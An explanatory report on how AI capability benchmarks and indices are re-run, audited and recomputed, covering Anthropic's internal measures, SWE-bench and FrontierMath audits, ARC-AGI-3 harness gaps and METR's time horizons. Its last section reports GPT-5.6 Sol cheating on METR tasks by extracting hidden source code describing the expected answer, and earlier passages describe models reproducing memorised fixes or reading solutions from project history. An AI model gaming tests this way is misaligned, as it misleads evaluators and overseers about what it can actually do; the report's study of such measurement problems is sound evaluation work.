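The third was that faster individual work doesn't speed up research by the same factor, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a survey that Anthropic later described as an informal opt-in poll, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity multiplier roughly ten times as large. If progress grows as a fixed power of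 productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19 and a current speed-up of about 1.3 times.

That estimate depends heavily on the exponent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.75. This implies an exponent of about 0.40, so progress would double if staff became 5.6 times as productive, rather than 40 times. Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation behind its own figure, so readers can't tell how close the company is to its threshold.

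Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case it found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. The company notes that it checked only positive claims, so the checks could lower its estimate of the model's contribution but were unlikely to raise it.

### Measures of research that only the company can make

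Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. The argument is sound, because a model can improve on every coding benchmark while researchers spend their time waiting for computing power, and only their employer can see that.

One example of such evidence is CoBench, an internal test that Anthropic describes in its September system card. A model receives the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. The tasks come from the work that the threshold concerns, and no outside organisation could have written them.

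CoBench scores didn't follow the AECI closely. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, and Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview on an earlier run. Anthropic suggests the first result may be an artifact of the test, because its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, and because the model tended to investigate more briefly. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic offered it after seeing a surprising score, and outsiders can't examine the transcripts. The company also thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, a figure that rests on its own judgement.

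Anthropic's index of research automation estimates how much of the company's research AI has taken over, and Anthropic's own models make the ratings. Errors in these ratings can distort the trend as well as the level. Suppose Claude did the main work on 5% of projects, and a Claude rater identified all of these but also wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the rest. The index would be 14.5%. If the true share doubled to 10% over the next six months, and a newer rater identified all of those projects but wrongly credited Claude with only 5% of the rest, the index would still be 14.5%.

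The opposite error could make a flat trend look like rapid automation. Using the same rater for every period would remove the error caused by changing raters, and having people regrade a random sample would help measure the rest.

### FrontierMath and the developer as funder

Developers can also influence tests that independent organisations build. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only around then, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them, and said it had been unable to disclose the partnership earlier.

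OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, and the two tests used different amounts of computing power and different sets of problems.

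A developer that promised not to train on a benchmark's problems could still benefit from having them. It could test several versions of a model and release the one that scored best, or adjust its prompts until the score rose. A held-out set of problems the developer has not seen guards against some of this, but it has to be large. If a model solves a quarter of the problems, its score on a set of 50 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so only a substantial advantage on the problems the developer had seen would be noticeable.

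### What outsiders can and can't check

Because Anthropic's internal tests are private, their answers stay off the internet and rivals can't prepare for them. But Anthropic also trains the models, and its staff can still use the tests to guide training. They may do so with good intentions, by working on the areas where the models score poorly.

METR, an outside evaluator, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of staff, and ran a few tests of its own. It could therefore judge Anthropic's reading of the evidence better than the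 public can, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

The AECI value for Mythos 5.1 used only 46 benchmarks, compared with those 212. Some of the 212 may measure something other than general capability, and others may have had no results for the new model. Without a list of the tests and a rule for including them, readers can't tell whether these reasons explain the difference or the selection happened to favour one conclusion.

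In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that sustained capability testing take place outside the leading AI companies, using held-out questions that are regularly replaced. But they think the companies are best placed to monitor how far AI has automated their own research, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be much less reliable. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share such measures when their competitors don't, and suggest common formats and industry agreements to address this.

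The AECI combines public and secret tests. It doesn't much need the secret ones to track general capability, since Anthropic says anyone can apply the method to public scores. Publishing the trend for public benchmarks alone, beside the internal trend, would show whether the jump at Mythos Preview appears in both. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, attempted a rough version of this comparison by converting Anthropic's values to the public scale with the help of a Claude model, and got a less impressive jump. But at least one of his converted scores, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match Epoch AI's published value, so his result is weak evidence.

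## Re-running the tests and checking their items

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its internal tests, but anyone with enough money can re-run a public benchmark. An outsider can also read the benchmark's questions and check whether the marking is fair. The two checks catch different errors. For example, if the answer key is wrong, a second run will usually reproduce the wrong score.

### How to repeat a result

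To repeat a published score, a tester has to match the conditions behind it, including the exact versions of the model and the benchmark, the harness, the effort level, the limit on answer length, the number of runs and the grader. For five benchmarks, Epoch AI publishes code very close to what it runs. It leaves each model at its default temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. It also plans to link every result to the exact revision of the code.

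Developers don't always run the whole test. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble, as Epoch AI notes in a study of what changes benchmark scores. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

A different grader can also change the result. On a corrected version of the maths benchmark Omni-MATH, switching the judge model changed the order of five leading models. Human reviewers found that one of the judges was wrong in 96% of the disagreements they checked.

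Even under identical conditions, a model's score varies between runs, so the tester needs an interval for the gap between the two results. Suppose a model always gets 130 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond right, always gets 28 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its expected score is 75.8%, and single runs vary around that with a standard deviation s of 1.6 points. If the developer averages a runs and the outsider averages b, the 95% margin on the gap is:

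1.96 × s × √(1/a + 1/b)

| Developer's runs | Outsider's runs | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±4.4 points |
| 1 | 4 | ±3.5 |
| 1 | 16 | ±3.2 |
| 16 | 16 | ±1.1 |

The choice of questions adds no error here because both sides used the same ones. If the developer ran the test only once, extra runs by the outsider soon do little to narrow the margin of error. A gap between the two scores that exceeds this margin suggests that something differed between the tests, but it doesn't show what. A smaller gap supports the developer's figure only weakly if the margin is wide.

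Epoch AI checks whether developers' GPQA Diamond scores are consistent with the accuracy and variation in its own runs, and has found that they generally are. This is reassuring about GPQA Diamond, but the benchmark is unusually easy to re-run.

### What changes a score when the model stays the same

GPQA Diamond needs only a prompt, a question and four possible answers, but Epoch AI found that four common testing programs word the prompt differently and use default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it varied these settings for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI says these differences weren't statistically significant, and that scores varied about as much when it kept the same configuration. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless presents the range as an effect of the configuration.

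Agent benchmarks leave more choices to the tester, because the harness also has to supply tools. Changing the agent software moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. With 500 problems, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so these effects are probably real. A tester can give every model the same simple software, which makes the comparison fairer, or use leading products such as Claude Code, which show more of what the best models can do. Epoch AI warns that customising the software for each model risks tuning it to the test.

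The programming interface used to run a model can also affect its score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the standard one on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. Both companies benefit when people use their interfaces, but a tester who ignores such differences may underrate a model.

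Many companies offer the same open-weight models on their own servers. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others.

This gap partly reflects failed requests. If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. A model that gets 80% of questions right would score 40% if half of its answers never arrived. Some providers also cut answers short, and one ran gpt-oss at the same effort level regardless of what the tester requested. Testers should therefore report how many requests failed and how many answers were cut short.

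Providers handled GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI says new models often have bugs that companies fix over time. Independent scores from the first days after a release, when interest is highest, may therefore be too low.

Faults in the test environment can also raise a score. The Decoder reports that the relatively small IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench because the environment contained each project's complete history, including later fixes, and the model looked up the solutions there. An outsider could have reproduced the score in the same environment without learning how well the model fixes bugs.

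### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A model can also have two very different scores without either being a mistake. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments with no instructions, and models are scored on how many actions they need compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

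The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
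|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different effort levels. Effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but very little with the adapter.

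OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why such a gap can arise. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the earliest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do.

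That is a good argument if someone wants to know what Astra can do in a product with these features, which is what the adapter score measures. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare developers, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Standard score is better for comparing developers, although the same interface may suit some models better than others. To compare products, a tester should give each developer's model its own adapter. If only one model had an adapter, the comparison would mix performance in a product with performance under the Standard harness.

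TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this mistake. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large improvement.

### Checking the items

In an item audit, unlike a re-run, reviewers examine questions, tests and answer keys to find items on which a correct answer would fail or a wrong one would pass. They can estimate the share of flawed items in the whole benchmark if they draw items at random. Checking mainly the items that models fail will probably reveal more faults for the same effort, but the share of flawed items in that sample won't apply to the rest of the benchmark.

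OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the second kind. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real open-source project, and a model solves it if its code passes tests hidden from the model. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by asking three experts to review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. For the audit, it picked 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported.

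The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't call for, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

The 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 problems. A faulty test can make a model keep failing, so we would expect fewer such faults among problems that o3 solved reliably. If the reviewers were right, about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were flawed. The true share could be higher, because the reviewers didn't check the other 362. Some of those might have tests so lax that a bad solution passes, which an audit of failures would miss.

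Tests that fail correct solutions lower the scores of capable models, but they can also reward memorisation. Suppose 82 of the 500 problems are flawed in this way. Model A solves 95% of the sound problems and none of the flawed ones, for a score of 79.4%. Model B solves 90% of the sound problems but also reproduces memorised copies of the original fixes for 31 flawed ones, for a score of 81.4%. B ranks higher despite solving fewer of the sound problems.

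OpenAI had similarly found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning contained information about that parameter from later versions of the software.

OpenAI looked for memorised answers more widely by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the benchmark in training, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

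### A benchmark with flaws in both directions

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two further reviews of those 286. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, which gave 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

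This percentage is a share of the whole benchmark, but it counts every task that passed the filter as sound. Checking some unflagged tasks would show how many faults the filter missed. Mixing them with the flagged ones, without telling the reviewers which were which, would also show how often reviewers call a sound task broken.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105.

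Some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. Other faults make correct solutions fail. The two kinds push a model's score in opposite directions, so the share of broken tasks alone doesn't show whether the published scores were too high or too low.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI competes with other companies on these benchmarks, so an independent audit would be useful. But OpenAI published examples of the faults in SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check, and its second audit contradicted its earlier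 advice.

### Correcting FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review of all the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI said most of the flags were probably right but that it would wait for a full human review before publishing new scores. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems.

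Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The audit covered the full set, so the 42% of problems corrected or removed is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, Epoch AI corrected or removed a similar share, 19 of 50 problems.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's article, repeats Epoch AI's statement that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. It also says GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That attribution looks doubtful. A score of 35% on 50 problems is about 18 correct answers. Even if the model had failed all seven removed problems and now solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have only 30 out of 43, or 70%. Different settings or chance probably contributed, and the article warns that its figures come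 from different sources and dates.

The way a benchmark's owner corrects scores depends on the fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that Epoch AI fixed in January 2026. For one, only the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the models' old answers and gave credit to five model configurations, all from OpenAI. For the other, the question was wrong, so models had to answer a corrected version. Epoch AI re-ran only the models that had scored above 10% on the tier, which saved money but gave weaker models no chance to gain the point.

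### Starting scores that were too low

Claims about how much a new method improves a model depend on the starting score as well as the final one. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for some of its answers. Several of these papers made the surprising claim that models reasoned better after training with random rewards or no external reward.

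Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores with official figures for the same models or with standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did under proper conditions. Likely causes of the low starting scores included unsuitable prompts, poor methods for extracting answers and limits that cut answers short. Training might then have mainly taught a model to fit the test's format, and the researchers could have achieved the same result by fixing the test.

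The paper *Spurious Rewards* reported that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a set of 500 maths problems by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. The model's starting score was about 49%, but a standardised evaluation had given it about 64%. Measured from the higher figure, the gain from random rewards would be about 6 points.

However, a better harness might have raised the trained model's score too. If it added 15 points to both scores, the gain would still be 21. Chandak and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they compared published numbers rather than re-running the models. As far as they knew, the papers' authors hadn't released the trained models. Their re-check therefore shows that the evidence for the claims was weak, but not that the claims were false. To settle the matter, someone would have to test the original and trained models in the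 same well-configured harness.

*Reasoning or Memorization* tested random rewards more directly, using problems whose answers couldn't have leaked into the training data. Only accurate rewards consistently improved performance on these problems, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from maths problems the models had already memorised.

### What outsiders can't repeat

Cost rules out many re-runs. Testers usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, but Epoch AI could afford only four runs per provider in its study, even though a company had paid for some of them. Running Astra once at each effort level on both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses cost about $360,000. Cost alone will probably prevent independent repeats of most published results on expensive agent benchmarks.

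Closed models are also harder to re-test because the developer may update or withdraw them. A tester who gets a lower score six months later may not be able to tell whether the first result was inflated or the model has changed. A tester can keep a copy of an open-weight model, although the software that runs it can still affect the score.

Outsiders can't exactly repeat a test whose questions are private. They could run the 12 FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI has published, but for a model that solves half of such problems, a score on 12 has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A benchmark's owner also has to decide whom to trust with the questions. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own servers are the natural reference for a correct score but often offer weaker data security than other providers.

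Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release trained models and the models' answers to individual questions. Outsiders could use the answers to find grading errors and failed requests without paying for another run. The owner of a private benchmark might have to withhold the text of the answers because it could reveal the questions, but could still publish whether each answer was right or wrong.

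## Recomputing a score from published results

Recomputing a headline score from existing results costs almost nothing, while re-running a test can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ho and colleagues published the code for their index, which usually takes a few seconds to fit to 179 models. With this kind of access, an outsider can check how much a score depends on how the publisher chose to combine the results.

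The analyst obtains the score matrix, notes its date and reproduces the published number using the publisher's method. The analyst then changes one choice at a time, such as the benchmarks, the weights, the rescaling, the treatment of missing scores or the statistical model. The analyst should report all the results, including those that leave the ranking unchanged.

If an analyst doesn't first reproduce the published result, a different answer later could be the analyst's own mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) follows this order, although it re-analyses a productivity experiment, not a benchmark. METR had timed 16 programmers on 246 tasks, with and without AI tools. The re-analysis first reproduced METR's result exactly: tasks took 18.8% longer with AI (95% interval 1.6% to 39.0%). It then found that the same data also support the headline that AI increased the programmers' hours by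 24%. The 18.8% figure averages proportional changes across tasks, while the 24% figure compares hours, which gives long tasks more weight.

Checking the arithmetic can also turn up small discrepancies. Ho and colleagues write in their main text that the growth in capability corresponds to time horizons doubling about every five months, but the calculation in their footnote gives four months.

### Leave-one-out, resampling and the full grid

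In a leave-one-out analysis, the analyst recomputes the score with each test removed in turn. Model A from the earlier example scored 90, 60 and 30 on three tests, and model B scored 80, 62 and 40. With equal weights, B leads by 60.7 to 60.0. Without the first test, B leads by 51 to 45. Without the second, they tie at 60, and without the third, A leads by 75 to 71. B's overall lead therefore depends on the third test.

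Removing one of three tests discards a third of the evidence, so two models with close scores will often change places. A ranking that reversed after removing one test out of 40 would be more worrying. Leave-one-out can make an index look more robust than it is if several tests measure much the same skill, so the analyst should also remove whole groups of tests, as Anthropic did with the AECI.

Benchmark resampling means drawing a new set of benchmarks at random from the existing ones, usually with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. For A and B, there are 27 equally likely draws of three tests. B leads in 17 of them and A in 10, which is only weak support for B. The method assumes the benchmarks are a random sample of all the tests the index could have included, but benchmarks are rarely chosen that way.

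Resampling also needs enough benchmarks or tasks to draw from. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, resampled families of similar tasks 1,000 times. In the newer of METR's two datasets, every model in the re-analysis had results on at least 63 families. In the older one, some models had results on as few as five, and resampling five families can't show much about how the results would differ with other families included.

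Changing one choice at a time can miss how choices interact. A full grid of analyses covers every combination of defensible options. The next table shows this grid for A and B, with two types of average, two sets of weights and four sets of tests. Each cell gives the leader and the size of the lead.

| Tests included | Arithmetic mean, equal weights | Geometric mean, equal weights | Arithmetic mean, first test counts double | Geometric mean, first test counts double |
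|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | B by 0.7 | B by 3.8 | A by 2.0 | B by 1.3 |
| Without the first | B by 6.0 | B by 7.4 | – | – |
| Without the second | Tie | B by 4.6 | A by 3.3 | B by 1.1 |
| Without the third | A by 4.0 | A by 3.1 | A by 6.0 | A by 5.1 |

B leads in seven of the 14 analyses, A leads in six, and they tie in one. When all three tests are included, giving the first extra weight puts A ahead only under the arithmetic mean. An analyst who changed one choice at a time would miss that the effect of the weighting depends on the type of mean.

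The count depends on which options the grid includes, so it is not a probability. Adding more geometric means would give B more wins without adding evidence. The analyst should therefore decide which options are defensible before seeing the results, because someone who chooses the grid afterwards can make almost any ranking look fragile or robust.

### Giving overlapping benchmarks less weight

When all benchmarks have equal weight, a skill counts for more if several similar benchmarks test it. Removing the near-duplicates would solve this but throw away data. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, keep all the benchmarks and give less weight to those that resemble others. They compiled 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering about a tenth of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs.

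Like Epoch AI, Lin and Lin fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. They also use a language model to convert a short description of each benchmark into a list of numbers, and from these they calculate how similar each pair of descriptions is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each benchmark's weight before normalisation is:

weight = 1 / (sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself)

A benchmark with no similarity to any other gets a weight of 1. Five identical listings get 0.2 each, so together they count as one benchmark. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 get 0.67 each, or 1.33 together.

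To test the method, Lin and Lin added four copies of a benchmark, with the same scores, and repeated this separately for each of eight benchmarks. With equal weights, the copies moved models by an average of 1.9 places. With the similarity weights, the average fell to 0.6 places, although one model still moved by 44.

When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had scores for the copies, the weights did worse than equal weights, with an average movement of 0.76 places compared with 0.68. For a model with only the original score, the benchmark counted for a fifth of its intended weight, because the rest went to copies for which the model had no scores. Lin and Lin then calculated the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it had results, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

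An analyst can easily create such duplicates by accident. When Lin and Lin added Artificial Analysis' measurements of 13 benchmarks to the developers' figures, those benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 34% to 44% under equal weighting. With the per-model weights and shared descriptions, their share rose only from 34% to 36%.

Partial overlap between tests can be harder to find than an exact copy. The OpenVLM Leaderboard averages eight tests of models that process images, including MathVista and MMStar. MMStar took 345 of its 1,500 questions from MathVista, and Lin and Lin found the same question about a timetable in both. Descriptions may not reveal that two tests share questions. In a separate check, benchmarks with similar descriptions were hardly more likely than others to show the same unexpected strengths and weaknesses in models.

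The similarity weights also barely changed how well the index predicted rankings on withheld benchmarks. The method limits double counting, but there is little evidence that it measures capability better.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An analyst who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. If there are no real differences in 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% level is 64%. Lin and Lin use the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

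Lin and Lin found that a large pool of benchmarks predicted rankings on withheld tests better than a selected set of ten did. The gain in rank correlation was 0.036, with a corrected p-value of 0.011. Some benchmarks in the pool had inconsistent testing conditions, so they repeated the comparison without 38 of them. The gain fell to 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.050. This interval excludes zero, but the p-value after correcting for 20 comparisons was 0.61.

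This last gain stayed between 0.015 and 0.028 when any one family of benchmarks was left out. So no single family produced it, but it could still be due to chance, because a leave-one-out check doesn't test statistical significance.

The correction covers comparisons between methods. Lin and Lin publish a single ability estimate for each model, so their corrected p-values don't show which gaps between models are larger than chance.

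### Which positions in a published ranking survive

Lin and Lin compared their method with one published ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, using the company's results on 14 benchmarks as of 3 September 2026. Across 603 model configurations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and shared 17 of their top 20 configurations, but individual positions were less stable.

| Model and effort setting | Rank on the index | Rank after recomputation |
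|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 3 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max | joint 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | joint 6 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 9 | 12 |
| Kimi K3, max | 17 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 22 | 10 |

First place and the broad order did not change. The exact positions below first place are not very reliable, because the estimates are very close together and most of the leading models had scores on only six of the 14 benchmarks. Ninth and sixteenth place, for example, differ by 0.03 on a scale where the standard deviation across all the models is 1.

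The agreement about first place is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both rankings rely on Artificial Analysis' own test results and an error in those results could affect both. The index values in the comparison, 65.7 for Fable 5.1 and 61.2 for Astra, match version 4.1, so the recomputation can't settle whether Artificial Analysis was right to show the two models tied on version 4.3 a few days later.

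### Epoch AI's index of cyber capability

Recomputation can also test a developer's claim about a single model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it described a leap in finding software vulnerabilities and in developing exploits, which are ways of using a vulnerability to attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen public sets of cybersecurity results, using a modified version of the ECI method. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development.

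On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development.

Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which some testers had used, but that the April version was much stronger. An analyst who put both versions in one row of the score matrix would have underestimated the jump in capability.

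Epoch AI also had to decide what counted as a perfect score. ExploitGym contains 898 vulnerabilities, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them can be exploited in the required way. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, which turns a raw score of 50% into 77%. It reports that setting the perfect score at any value of 50% or more would have led to similar results, a sensitivity check that more publishers should include.

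Epoch AI's analysis is independent of Anthropic but relies partly on data that isn't. Much of the improvement came from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic created. Recomputing the score without each source in turn would be a useful check. Missing data may also have lowered the model's score. The institute reported that Mythos Preview completed one of its simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten, but Epoch AI couldn't use this result because the institute hadn't published the model's average progress.

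Epoch AI could not confirm that Mythos Preview was a similar leap at finding vulnerabilities, because no suitable benchmark was still hard enough, so it looked at the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. These were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and more searching could have found more flaws even with an older model. On curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity.

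### How analysis choices move METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the headline version of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It also links to the analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can recompute the figure. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h the model's time horizon, and β how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

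In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A very capable model passes most tasks in the suite, so there is little data on where its success rate drops to half, and a flatter curve puts that point at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

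METR also recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better, because the curve no longer had to be as flat to fit the model's occasional failures on easy tasks. The headline score therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

In the same note, leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on five public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. METR also tried to adjust for errors in the human times. It has probably overestimated them for the longest tasks in the suite, which would make the best models' time horizons too long.

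Combining these choices gives a grid of values in hours for Opus 4.6. METR reports the adjusted values and the percentage changes, and the unadjusted values can be calculated from them.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for errors in human times | Private tasks only | Private tasks only, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Allows for rare failures on any task | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
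| Same slope for every model | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

METR's headline figure is the highest of the 16. METR had chosen the basic approach long before Opus 4.6 existed, so this isn't evidence that it picked a flattering method. The adjustment for human times is also very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out a reduction of between 0% and 60%. But a reader who saw only "12 hours" would not know that most of the alternatives give lower figures.

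METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Its confidence intervals, which reflect the choice of tasks, often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. For Opus 4.6, that would be roughly 6 to 24 hours, a range that includes most of the values in the grid.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A decision about scoring had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

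| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It would also make the model look too capable if the model cheated mostly on tasks it found hard.

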